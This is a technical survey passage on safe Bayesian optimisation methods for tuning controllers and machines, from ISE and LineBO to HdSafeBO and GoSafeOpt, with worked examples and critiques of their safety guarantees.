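SafeOpt and StageOpt use the width of an interval as a proxy for how informative a test would be, and GoOSE does the same when choosing among the inputs near its target. A wide interval is a poor guide if the test reveals little about the uncertified inputs or if the measurement is very noisy. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduced ISE, a method that replaces the width with a direct measure of what a test reveals about safety.

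ISE begins with the probability $p$ that an input $z$ is unsafe, which follows from the GP's mean and standard deviation there. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

$$H(z) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when $p$ is 50%. It falls to 0.33 at 10% and to 0.06 at 1%. For each certified input $x$, ISE calculates how far a test at $x$ would reduce the entropy at $z$ on average over the possible readings $y$:

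$$I(x,z) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(z \mid x, y)\big].$$

It then searches for the pair of inputs $x$ and $z$ with the largest reduction and tests $x$. $z$ can be anywhere, but in practice it usually lies just outside the safe set, where safety is most in doubt. The exact average has no simple formula, so Bottero and colleagues use a close approximation they can compute directly.

The next table shows the approximation for three candidate tests. The input $z$ has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and the model's standard deviation is 1 at each candidate.

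| Candidate | Correlation with $z$ | Noise (standard deviation) | Expected fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

If all three are expanders, SafeOpt ranks them equally because their intervals are equally wide. ISE ranks A highest because B's measurement is too noisy and C is only weakly related to $z$.

ISE needs no Lipschitz constant to find expanders and certifies inputs by their own lower bounds. It also doesn't need a grid, because it can search a continuous range for the best pair of inputs. That search has twice as many dimensions as the tuning problem, so it also becomes difficult with many parameters.

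On 100 random functions of two inputs, ISE certified at least as much of the range as StageOpt with any of the Lipschitz constants tried. StageOpt's results varied considerably with that constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues' variant, which finds expanders by adding an imaginary measurement to the GP, did about as well as ISE. Much of ISE's advantage over StageOpt therefore seems to come from dropping the Lipschitz constant rather than from measuring information.

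The Lipschitz constant $L$ causes trouble with a safety function such as $e^{-x} + 0.05$, which is high on the left and levels off just above the threshold of 0 on the right. On a grid with steps of 0.1 and with $L = 1$, an input with a known value of 0.05 can't be an expander, because it could only certify inputs within 0.05 of itself. If the user sets $L$ too low, almost every safe input counts as an expander, and StageOpt runs tests on the left, where nothing remains to be learned about safety. Bottero and colleagues observed both failures.

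ISE only explores, so the 2024 paper combines it with MES to add optimisation. The resulting algorithm, ISE-BO, calculates how much testing each certified input would reveal about the safety of another input and about the best value. It tests the input for which the larger of these two figures is highest. Both are amounts of information, so they need no unit conversion, but Bottero and colleagues note that the comparison works best when performance and safety have the same scale.

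ISE-BO is presented as more efficient than SafeOpt, but the two performed about equally in most of the experiments in its paper. These included a simulated Furuta pendulum and 50 random functions, whether or not the same function measured both performance and safety. ISE-BO was clearly better in two cases. In the first, the function had a long stretch just above the safety threshold, and SafeOpt crossed that stretch quickly only with a suitable Lipschitz constant. In the second, the function had two equally high peaks, and measurements were much noisier around one of them. ISE-BO concentrated on the less noisy side, while SafeOpt sampled both sides and stayed close to the start. To get this second benefit, a user must know where the measurements are noisy.

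The 2022 theorem guarantees only that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. It doesn't guarantee that the search certifies everything it could have reached. The 2024 theorem does, for a finite set of inputs, but its bound again includes the number of safe inputs as a factor. Both papers used a multiplier of 2 in their experiments, so the safety guarantee didn't cover those runs.

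### When more of one input is always riskier

Engineers sometimes know that increasing an input increases the danger. For example, more torque makes a pendulum swing further, and a higher dose usually has stronger side effects. Losalka and Scarlett use this knowledge to derive a bound that doesn't depend on the number of grid points.

They write the inputs as $(s, x)$, where $s$ is the risky input and $x$ stands for all the others. The measured quantity $f(s,x)$ never decreases as $s$ increases, and an input is safe if $f(s,x) \le h$, so $h$ is an upper limit here. Setting $s$ to 0 is safe for every $x$. Their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, chooses a test in two steps:

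1. For every $x$, it finds the largest $s$ at which the upper confidence bound does not exceed $h$.
2. Among these candidates, one for each $x$, it tests the one with the largest standard deviation.

Suppose the largest certified torque is 0.4 for the first starting angle, 0.7 for the second and 0.2 for the third, with standard deviations of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15. The algorithm picks the most uncertain candidate, so it tests a torque of 0.7 at the second angle. All lower torques at that angle are also safe, because the function can't increase as the torque falls. Every test is at the current limit and can move it outwards, so the algorithm needs neither expanders nor a Lipschitz constant. Because it favours uncertainty, it doesn't get stuck on one promising $x$, as a plain upper-confidence rule would.

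After $T$ tests, the algorithm knows the safety limit for every $x$ with an error in $f$ of at most

$$\varepsilon = 2\beta_T\sqrt{\frac{8\gamma_T}{T}}.$$

Solving for $T$ gives $32\beta_T^2\gamma_T/\varepsilon^2$. SafeOpt's bound has $C_1(N+1)$ in place of the 32. With 10,000 reachable inputs and a noise level of 0.1, $C_1(N+1)$ is about 17,300, so the monotone bound is more than 500 times lower for the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The monotone bound is still a large number of tests, but a finer grid no longer increases it.

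The regret also provably grows more slowly than the number of tests for common smooth kernels. Regret here means how far each test stays below the limit $h$, so the guarantee suits someone who wants to push every condition as close to the limit as safely possible. It doesn't cover finding the best setting when performance is a separate function.

In experiments on synthetic functions and a simulated pendulum, SafeOpt sometimes took more than ten times as much computing time as M-SafeUCB, even with a nearly exact Lipschitz constant. When the constant was too high, SafeOpt found few or no expanders and behaved much like M-SafeUCB, but still spent time looking for them. The measurements were free of noise, each experiment had only five repetitions, and the software refitted the kernel during the run, which violates an assumption of the safety theorem.

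M-SafeUCB's tests remain safe even if the function isn't monotone, as long as the confidence bounds are valid and $s = 0$ is safe, because the algorithm checks the upper bound at the exact input it tests. However, its conclusion that everything below a tested limit is safe may then be wrong. For example, a machine that resonates at half speed may run smoothly at full speed, and M-SafeUCB would then include half speed in its safe range without having tested it.

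## Tuning more than three parameters

A drone's position controller may have two gains to tune, but a walking robot or a particle accelerator can have ten or forty settings. Adding inputs causes two problems that need different remedies. The number of calculations per iteration grows rapidly, and each test provides information about a smaller share of the search range. The table shows both effects for inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1.

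| Inputs | Grid points at 100 values per input | Values per input on a grid of at most 10,000 points | Share of the range within 0.3 of a central input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 28% |
| 3 | 1 million | 21 | 11% |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 2 | 0.0015% |

The search for expanders adds to the computation, because SafeOpt compares safe grid points with unsafe ones. If half of the points are safe, there are up to 25 million pairs to compare for two inputs and 2.5 × 10²³ for six. A coarser grid reduces the number of pairs but can stop the safe set from growing. With six inputs and four values for each, neighbouring values are a third of the range apart. If a test certifies only inputs up to 0.3 of the range away, even the nearest grid point is out of reach, and the search never leaves the seed.

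The second problem remains even with unlimited computing power. In the earlier example, LoSBO certified everything within 0.3 of the tested input as safe. With ten parameters, covering the whole range would take more than 66,000 such regions.

Reaching one good setting takes far fewer tests than covering the whole range. If each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a corner is about 1.6 from the centre with ten inputs, just over twice as far as with two. Six tests in the right direction could reach it if each extended the region certified as safe by 0.3. Methods for many inputs therefore search near the best setting found so far, or assume the function has a simpler structure than SafeOpt assumes.

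### Choosing tests without a grid

The variant of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant certifies an input as safe using the lower confidence bound at that input, which it can compute without a grid. It uses the grid only to search for the certified input most worth testing. An optimiser can do this search instead, because the search uses only the GP model and needs no tests on the machine.

In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues used a particle swarm to tune more than three parameters. A particle swarm is a set of points that move through the search range, each drawn towards both its own best position so far and the swarm's best. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022) write in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* that the method keeps SafeOpt's confidence intervals but changes how it chooses tests, and that it needs extra adjustments for the swarm to work well. Fiedler and colleagues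 regard its safety guarantees as only heuristic. A swarm can also overlook a useful expander, so failing to find one does not prove that the search is complete.

Zagorowska and colleagues kept SafeOpt's definitions of maximisers and expanders. They look for the most uncertain maximiser by solving one optimisation problem and the most uncertain expander by solving another. The second problem is harder because its solution is a pair of inputs. One is already certified, and the other is not but would be after a favourable measurement at the first. Tuning three gains therefore involves six unknowns. They solve both problems by pattern search, which checks a few points around the current one, doubles the spacing when it finds an improvement and halves it when none of them is better.

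Zagorowska and colleagues tuned three gains of a simulated ball-screw drive, with a limit on growing oscillations. SafeOpt took 56 seconds on a grid of 2,500 points and reached a cost of 4.3. Their new version took 17 seconds and reached 3.4. However, it ran for eight iterations, compared with five for SafeOpt, so the extra tests may explain part of the reduction in cost. Saving 39 seconds matters little when each test is an experiment on a real machine. SafeOpt can also already handle three gains. The paper left the new version's effect on the safety guarantee to future work.

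LoS-GP-UCB, which Fiedler and colleagues developed from LoSBO, has a stronger safety guarantee. It applies GP-UCB's upper-confidence rule inside LoSBO's safe set, which is made up of balls around the tested inputs. LoSBO's proof still applies, so every test is safe if the slope and noise limits are correct. To check whether a new input is safe, the algorithm compares it with each earlier reading, so after 50 tests it makes 50 comparisons, whether there are two parameters or ten.

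The algorithm has no expanders, so it samples at the edge of the safe set only when that edge looks promising. It could therefore get stuck at a local optimum, as SAFE-UCB sometimes did. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on functions of two, six and ten inputs, a range they call moderately high-dimensional.

The slope limit also tends to rise with the number of inputs. If the value can change at a rate of 3 along any one input, it may change at a rate of up to 3√10, or about 9.5, when ten inputs change together. A reading that certified a radius of 0.3 with one input then certifies only 0.095, so the search has to cover a larger range in shorter safe steps.

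### Searching along lines

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, proposed LineBO, which searches one line at a time:

1. It draws a line through the best input found so far, for example in a random direction.
2. It runs SafeOpt on that line.
3. It moves to the best input on the line and draws another line through it.

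A single GP covers all the inputs, so readings from earlier lines remain useful. A line needs about 100 grid points, however many inputs there are. A certified radius of 0.3 covers 60% of a line of length 1, compared with 0.0015% of the whole range with ten inputs. SafeOpt certifies every test on the line, so its safety guarantee carries over and still requires a correct kernel and norm bound.

LineBO works best close to an optimum. Kirschner and colleagues prove that if the function has a single smooth peak there, each line search shrinks the shortfall from the optimum by a fixed proportion on average, until the shortfall is about as small as the error of the line searches. For a perfectly round peak with ten inputs, that proportion is at least a tenth, so seven line searches are enough to halve the shortfall on average. With 40 inputs, halving it takes up to 28.

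Their guarantee for the whole range is much weaker. After $K$ random lines, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K}\right)^{2/(d_e-1)} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of each line search, and $d_e$ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function varies. A machine may have 40 settings, many combinations of which have no effect, and LineBO benefits from this without the user having to specify those combinations. Halving the first term takes twice as many lines if $d_e$ is 3, 32 times as many if it is 11, and about a million times as many if it is 41.

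The formula also assumes that each search finds the best input on its line. SafeOpt may not find it, because an unsafe stretch can separate the best input from the starting point. With safety constraints, LineBO is therefore better understood as a local search.

Kirschner and colleagues used it to tune up to 40 parameters of SwissFEL, an X-ray laser in Switzerland. They aimed to maximise the energy of the X-ray pulses while keeping electron losses below a limit. A measurement takes less than a second, so the algorithm can search hundreds of lines. A drone limited to 30 flights could search only three lines at ten tests per line.

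On an accelerator, safety can also depend on how far a setting moves between tests, because the feedback systems that keep the beam stable may be unable to follow an abrupt change. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, therefore limited the step size. With each parameter scaled to a range of 1, their version first tests settings within 0.1 of the current best. It then searches along the line from the old best setting to the new one, with the same limit on each test.

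They tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints, on SwissFEL and on a high-intensity proton accelerator where each loss monitor has its own limit. They describe the results as promising. Modern accelerators have protective systems that stop the beam when losses are too high. This makes them a more forgiving test than a drone, although a shutdown wastes time and damage is still possible.

Operators can watch a plot of the model along each line and adjust the length scale if the fit looks poor. On a synthetic function, length scales of 0.1 and 0.2 worked, but 0.5 gave a wrong safe set after the first test and led to an unsafe test. The plots help catch obvious errors, but they can't show a sudden drop beyond all the measurements.

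### Assuming that the inputs act separately

An additive kernel treats the function as a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few inputs. If $z_i$ is an ordinary kernel for input $i$ alone, the first-order and second-order additive kernels for $D$ inputs are

$$k_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i, \qquad k_2 = \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j.$$

The first allows each input its own effect, and the second allows interactions between pairs. With ten inputs, the first has 10 terms and the second has 45.

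The additivity assumption makes each test far more informative. Suppose a controller has ten gains and has been tested once, with a noiseless reading of 1. The safety threshold is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1 and the confidence bounds use a multiplier of 2. If the user wants to change one gain by one length scale, an ordinary squared exponential kernel gives a lower bound of −0.98 at the new setting, so the variant without a Lipschitz constant rejects it. A first-order additive kernel that gives each gain a tenth of the variance raises the lower bound to 0.41, and the variant accepts the setting.

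It would accept any value of that gain, because the kernel assumes that one gain can cause only a tenth of the variance, so the lower bound never falls below 0.03. This assumption is dangerous if a single gain can make the controller unstable.

Interactions between parameters cause a second danger. Suppose raising gain A alone lowers the reading from 1 to 0.7, and raising gain B alone does the same. A first-order model then predicts 0.4 for raising both, with no uncertainty. If raising both actually makes the controller unstable, no confidence multiplier will exclude that setting.

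*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) introduces SafeCtrlBO, which combines additive kernels of several orders. If low-order interactions describe the functions well, the information gain depends on the highest order included instead of the total number of inputs. This lowers both the theoretical number of tests and the theoretical multiplier. Including every order allows the model to capture all interactions, but according to the paper, it also takes more computation and weakens this advantage.

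*Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adds a kernel-selection step to make the additive method more efficient. Using safe data to choose a kernel has the same weakness as using them to fit a length scale, because the data contain no evidence of an interaction that appears only at unsafe settings.

For ordinary optimisation, *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models* (2015) reports that an additive model beat the standard approach even when the function was not additive. This is a good reason to use an additive model to choose tests, but not to certify that they are safe.

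### Dividing the inputs among several agents

Some systems, such as a line of trucks that keep a fixed distance from one another, consist of separate machines with their own settings. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, each machine, or agent, models only its own parameter and those of its direct neighbours. In a chain, each agent therefore models at most three parameters, however long the chain is.

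The other agents' parameters still affect the result, so an agent may see different values for the same local settings. The algorithm treats these differences as changes in the function over time. Each agent's kernel includes a time factor, which the agent uses to predict the function at the next test.

Each agent proposes values for itself and its neighbours but normally applies only its own, so the resulting combination may be one that no agent has certified as safe. The agents take turns as the "expert", whose neighbours must apply the values it proposed for them. This is mainly meant to stop exploration from stalling, but it also ensures that at least the expert's neighbourhood uses a combination the expert considers safe. Whether the test is safe still depends on how well the expert's model predicts the effect of more distant agents, and the prediction may be wrong if one of them makes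 an unusually large change.

All the experiments were simulations. With four and with eight agents, each tuning one parameter, the algorithm improved the result over 50 tests and stayed above the safety threshold. With eight agents, it also beat versions without communication or without the time factor. In another version, every agent modelled all eight parameters. This should have worked best in theory, but the grid had to be so coarse that the agents failed to explore. With 20 values per parameter, for instance, three parameters make 8,000 combinations and eight make 25.6 billion.

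In the truck simulation, four vehicles followed a leader and each tuned one gain. The algorithm improved the result in 50 trials without a crash. The method is useful where the machines are already separate and mostly affect their neighbours, but not for a robot whose ten gains all interact.

### HdSafeBO: testing whatever might be safe

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tests its algorithm, HdSafeBO, on the largest problems, with up to 3,575 parameters. HdSafeBO compresses the inputs into fewer variables and searches a box around the best safe input found so far. The box grows after repeated successes and shrinks after repeated failures, and an unsafe result counts as a failure.

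HdSafeBO's important change is to the safety rule. SafeOpt admits an input if its lower confidence bound is above the threshold, whereas HdSafeBO requires only the upper bound to be above it. HdSafeBO therefore excludes an input only if the model predicts with high confidence that it is unsafe. The table compares the two rules for a threshold of 0 and a multiplier of 2.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Probability of being safe | Lower-bound rule | HdSafeBO |
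|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99% | admits | admits |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 50% | rejects | admits |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 11% | rejects | admits |
| −0.9 | 0.4 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 1% | rejects | rejects |

The second row describes an input about which nothing is known. HdSafeBO may test such an input immediately, so it can jump between separate safe regions and isn't limited by a sparse set of candidates.

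Wei and colleagues call their guarantee probabilistic safety. It states that each test is safe with a probability of at least $\alpha$, provided that the multiplier satisfies

$$\Phi(\beta) \le 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a positive multiplier, $\alpha$ must be below 50%. With the multiplier of 2 that they used in their experiments, it is at most 2.3%. The guarantee would therefore hold even if about 98% of the tests were unsafe. A user who wants each test to be safe with 90% probability needs a multiplier of −1.28, which turns the upper bound into a lower bound and brings back the caution that HdSafeBO was meant to avoid.

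The upper-bound rule is far from hard safety. It can guarantee at most a 50% probability that each test is safe, and at that probability ten independent tests would all be safe in only about one run in a thousand. The guarantee also assumes that the safety function is a random draw from the GP.

A second theorem bounds the expected total violation, which is the sum of the amounts by which unsafe tests fall below the threshold. The bound contains the factor $1-\alpha$, which is about 0.98 for a multiplier of 2, so the choice of multiplier barely tightens it. The theorem doesn't limit how large a single violation can be.

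In the experiments, far more tests were safe than the guarantee requires, but most inputs were safe anyway. Wei and colleagues generated random functions of 1,000 inputs, only 40 of which mattered, and compressed the inputs to 50 dimensions. Over 500 tests, 81% of HdSafeBO's choices were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for five other methods. They had set the safety threshold at −0.75, and a GP with a standard deviation of 1 lies above that value at about 77% of inputs, so the other methods were no safer than random choice and HdSafeBO was only slightly safer. HdSafeBO did find clearly better inputs. SafeOpt never expanded its safe set.

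In the 3,575-parameter problem, a simulated hand with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. Wei and colleagues set a safety limit on how fast the bottle landed if dropped, equal to the average landing speed in random trials. They reduced the parameters to 325 with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of muscles that vary most in existing data. The data came from a controller they had already trained in the simulator. Someone who starts with a real machine and one safe setting has no such data. In the simulation, HdSafeBO learned to hold the bottle steadily, with fewer unsafe tests than the other methods.

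They also repeated this task with multipliers from 0 to 16 and found similar results, though safety was slightly worse at higher values. At 16, the rule excludes almost nothing. Removing the rule led to more unsafe tests early in the run, so the rule helps, but the exact multiplier seems to matter little.

The guarantee carries over from the compressed inputs to the original ones only if compression preserves the distances between them, because the kernel depends on those distances. Principal component analysis preserves distances within the reduced set of settings but excludes all others. For spinal stimulation, Wei and colleagues used a neural network that preserves distances only approximately. In their check, distances before and after compression had a correlation of 0.97. They warn that imperfect compression could lead to unsafe tests.

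The most encouraging evidence comes from a paraplegic patient with an electrode array on the spinal cord. The researchers began with 132 trials of standard settings, then ran 504 more over a month. HdSafeBO chose the settings for 441 of these. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. Three of the 441 settings (0.7%) were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury.

That rate is low, but it can't be attributed to the algorithm's guarantee. Therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers allowed only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience, so many dangerous settings were probably never available. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. It suits tasks where most settings are harmless and a violation is tolerable, but not a machine that breaks at the first violation.

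### Could a linear model be enough?

Recent results for ordinary optimisation suggest that problems with many inputs may need a simpler model. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual kernel with a linear one, which amounts to fitting a flat surface to the data. On its own, a linear model performs badly because it always proposes settings at the boundary of the search range. Mapping the inputs onto a sphere first avoids this. With 1,000 tests, the model matched the best existing methods on benchmarks with 60 to 6,392 inputs.

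These experiments don't show whether the approach works under safety constraints, because the method has no safety threshold and the main experiments compare only the best result found. One finding also suggests that applying the method directly to safe optimisation would be risky. On most benchmarks, the linear models predicted values less accurately than a standard kernel at random inputs, but about as accurately at the inputs the optimiser chose. A model that is accurate only where the optimiser searches can be enough for ordinary optimisation, but a safe search needs a model that predicts where the function falls below the threshold, including at inputs it has never tried.

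An example with one input shows the danger of an unmodified linear model. Suppose a controller scores 1.0 at a gain of 0.4 and 0.9 at a gain of 0.5, without noise. The model then predicts 0.5 at a gain of 0.9, with zero uncertainty. If the controller becomes unstable at a gain of 0.8, the model wrongly classifies this setting as safe, and multiplying the uncertainty by a larger factor cannot correct the error. A curved function has no finite norm under a linear kernel, so no norm bound in SafeOpt's theorem is valid.

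Doumont and colleagues also compare their model with a standard kernel whose length scale grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is a factor of 80 for 6,392 inputs. In SafeOpt, the same change would multiply by 80 the distance over which one test certifies safety, even though adding inputs doesn't make a machine respond more smoothly to each of them.

A linear model could still be useful for choosing tests inside LoSBO's safe set, where safety doesn't depend on the model.

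## Reaching safe regions separated from the starting point

SafeOpt expands its safe set outwards from the seed, so an unsafe region between the seed and the best setting can permanently prevent it from reaching that setting. For example, a motor may run smoothly at low and high speeds but shake violently at a resonance in between. If speed is the only input and the seed is a low speed, SafeOpt never reaches the safe high speeds.

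### Why the safe set cannot cross a gap

This example uses the inputs 0, 0.1, ..., 1 again, with a safety threshold of 0, a slope limit of 2 and the following true values.

| Input | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The search starts at the input 0.2, the seed. After many tests, SafeOpt knows the function's exact value at every input from 0 to 0.4. The value at the seed is 0.4, which certifies every input within 0.2 of it, so the safe set reaches the input 0.4. The value there is only 0.1, enough to certify another 0.05. The safe set stops growing, and SafeOpt recommends the seed, although the input 0.9 is better and also safe.

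With a correct slope limit, the slope rule can't certify 0.7 from any input on the left, because it would also certify the unsafe inputs 0.5 and 0.6, which are closer to that input. A slope limit of 0.8, for example, is too low, because the rule would then certify everything from the seed up to 0.7, including both unsafe inputs.

Even a model that gave the exact value at 0.9 wouldn't help, because SafeOpt certifies an input as safe only from another input already in the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the safe set can't grow beyond what perfect knowledge of the function would allow. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022), a paper on reaching separate safe regions, adds that an optimum out of SafeOpt's reach at the start stays out of reach however many tests follow.

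*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, where heat and sound can drive each other, tests SafeOpt on a problem with one input and two separate safe regions. The safe settings ran from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, with the optimum at 14. SafeOpt started in the lower region, stayed safe for 30 iterations and found the best setting in that region, but never reached 14.

The variant without a Lipschitz constant certifies each input by its own lower bound, so it could in principle certify the far region and leave out the gap. But far from all the tests, the GP falls back on its prior, which is too uncertain to certify anything under a sensible threshold. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, calculated how far certification can reach. Suppose there have been $N$ tests, and the kernel value between an untested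 input and each of them is at most $c$. With a prior variance of 1 and readings of about that size, the model's probability that the input is safe is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Nc/\sigma_n^2 - h}{\sqrt{1 - Nc^2/\sigma_n^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In their example there are ten tests, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the threshold is 0. A multiplier of 2 requires a probability of 97.7%, which the formula allows only if $c$ is at least about 0.002. With their kernel, $c$ falls to that level at a distance of 0.56. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away, so the model can't certify it.

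Li and colleagues conclude that such methods never explore the second region. The formula doesn't quite show this, because the distance grows with the number of tests and would be about 0.72 for 100 tests with the same kernel. They do note that in practice the GP certifies less than the formula allows.

### Telling a gap from a stalled search

A safe set can also stop growing because the confidence bounds are too wide, as in the runs with a large norm bound that never left the seed. The user can distinguish the two cases by checking the confidence interval at the edge of the safe set. If the interval at the input 0.4 in the example runs from 0.08 to 0.12, even a true value at the upper bound would extend the set by only 0.06. That is less than a grid step, so more tests there are pointless. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7, uncertainty has stalled the search, and more tests or tighter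 valid bounds may let the set grow again. Even if the set has reached a true edge, there may be no other safe region beyond it.

Some safe regions are separate only because of the chosen tolerance. Suppose a stretch with a value of 0.05 connects two safe regions. If the search learns values only to within 0.1, it can't certify a path along that stretch. If it learns them to within 0.02, it can advance in steps of 0.015 on a sufficiently fine grid. However, this increases SafeOpt's theoretical number of tests at least 25-fold. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where reducing the safety margin can merge separate regions.

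Lowering the threshold to −0.3 would also connect the two regions in the example, but this is justified only if the user knows that values of −0.1 are harmless. With two or more inputs, there may be a safe path around an unsafe area, so tuning an extra parameter can sometimes connect two regions.

### Starting from more than one seed

The simplest remedy is to give SafeOpt a second seed. If the user in the example also knows that 0.9 is safe, tests there might give a lower bound of 0.4, which would certify everything from 0.7 to 1 as safe. SafeOpt then uses the same model to compare the two regions and can rule out the left-hand inputs as maximisers. It may still use some of its tests at the edges of both regions. The second seed, like the first, must actually be safe.

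A seed in a second safe region is harder to find than the first seed. Cautious settings, such as Sukhija and colleagues' example of a mobile robot that barely moves, may all lie in one region, and the user may not know that another exists. Li and colleagues point out that these algorithms are harder to deploy because experts would have to supply safe data from every region.

A user with a simulator can map the safe regions beforehand by simulating a grid of settings, then pick a candidate from the interior of each region, since the simulated boundaries may be wrong. Each candidate still needs some independent evidence that it is safe before its first real test.

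Li and colleagues extend this with a multi-task model that includes data from a simulator or an earlier machine. In their example with two safe regions, data from a similar function made the model's predictions certain enough to certify the second region as safe without any test there on the new system. This approach requires no intervention during a trial, but the first test beyond the gap relies on data from another source, with the same risk as in other multi-task methods.

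Wei and colleagues' HdSafeBO can also jump between regions, but it gives up hard safety.

### GoSafe: interrupting a trial before it fails

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a robot's trial takes time, and someone watching a bad controller can often intervene before the robot hits anything. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to test settings that SafeOpt would have to reject. Their algorithm works as follows:

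1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can learn nothing more there. The state consists of everything that determines the system's future motion under a given controller, such as its positions and speeds.
2. It runs trials from other starting states, using only combinations of state and controller that it has certified. This shows which controllers keep the system safe from which states.
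3. It then tries an uncertified setting, beginning in a state from which a known controller is safe, and monitors the state throughout.
4. If the state reaches the border of the region where a backup is available, GoSafe switches to a controller that is safe from there and records the trial as stopped.
5. If the trial finishes without a switch, GoSafe adds the setting to the safe set and explores around it by repeating steps 1 and 2.

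A stopped trial doesn't prove that the setting was unsafe. GoSafe may try the setting again once it has backups for more states.

The switch works because the system's future depends only on its present state and the controller, so a controller that is safe from some state is safe however the system got there. If the norm bound, the slope limits and the other assumptions are correct, all of GoSafe's trials are safe with high probability. GoSafe therefore still needs the numbers that make SafeOpt hard to use, plus a slope limit for changes in the state.

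The theorem also guarantees that GoSafe finds a nearly optimal setting, but only among those it can reach. If the best controller drives the system through states with no known backup, GoSafe stops every trial of it.

### When a backup controller cannot help

The operator must be able to measure the state often enough and switch to a backup controller in time. An unmeasured quantity, such as the temperature of a motor winding, can make the backup fail even when the measured position and speed match those in an earlier safe trial.

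The safety limit must also apply to each moment separately, as a minimum distance from an obstacle does. A limit on a total doesn't work, because the new controller and the backup can each stay within it but exceed it together. For example, suppose a trial may use at most 100 units of energy. If the new controller has used 50 when the backup takes over, and the backup needs another 60, the trial uses 110.

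Once a patient has swallowed a tablet, doctors can't switch to a known safe dose, because giving it doesn't remove the first one and the drug's concentration in the blood may continue to rise. An infusion that doctors can stop is closer to what GoSafe requires, but only if the drug's effect fades before it does harm.

### GoSafeOpt: collecting backups from ordinary trials

GoSafe's second step is demanding because it searches settings and states together. For a robot arm with six state variables and two settings, 20 values of each would make 25.6 billion combinations. The operator may also have to start the machine from many positions and speeds.

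Sukhija and colleagues remove this step in their algorithm, GoSafeOpt. The controller used in a safe trial is a valid backup for every state the trial passes through, because the rest of the trial from that state was safe. GoSafeOpt therefore records the states visited in every safe trial, and these trials all begin from the usual starting state. In their experiments, each trial typically added 50 to 100 points to this record.

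The algorithm alternates between a local and a global search. The local search is SafeOpt, run until it meets its usual stopping condition. The global search then tries the most uncertain setting outside the safe set, with a backup ready. If the trial finishes without switching to the backup, the new setting becomes another seed and the local search resumes. Otherwise, the global search tries another setting.

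An uncertified trial continues only while at least one recorded state $s_b$, visited under a safe setting $a$, satisfies

$$l(a) - L_s\,(\|s-s_b\| + \Xi) \ge 0.$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $l(a)$ is the lower bound on the safety value of $a$, and $L_s$ limits how fast the safety value changes with the state. $\Xi$ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement.

For example, suppose $l(a) = 0.5$, $L_s = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.1$. The trial may continue while the present state is within 0.15 of the recorded one, because the distance can then be at most 0.25 at the next measurement. At that distance, the backup's safety value is still at least $0.5 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0$, so it is still safe to switch. If $\Xi$ were really 0.2, the switch could come too late.

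Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating $\Xi$ from a model, a simulator or controlled experiments, for instance with the initial controller. If that controller is gentle, the estimate may be too small, because $\Xi$ must also hold for untested, aggressive controllers. Noisy state measurements require a larger $\Xi$.

GoSafeOpt avoids the search over states, but it can only use backups near states it has already visited. Sukhija and colleagues argue that good controllers often pass through states similar to those visited by other safe controllers. This is plausible for an arm following a fixed path, but less so for a legged robot that has only walked and would have to run to improve, because none of its recorded states would be close to those it would pass through when running.

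### What the robot experiments found

The table summarises the results of both algorithms. In the path-following tasks, the comparison was with the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt.

| Experiment | Settings tuned | Tests per run | Unsafe tests | Result compared with SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoSafe, real Furuta pendulum | 2 | more than 120 | none | slightly better |
| GoSafeOpt, simulated arm reaching a point | 2 | 200 | about 0.1% | considerably better |
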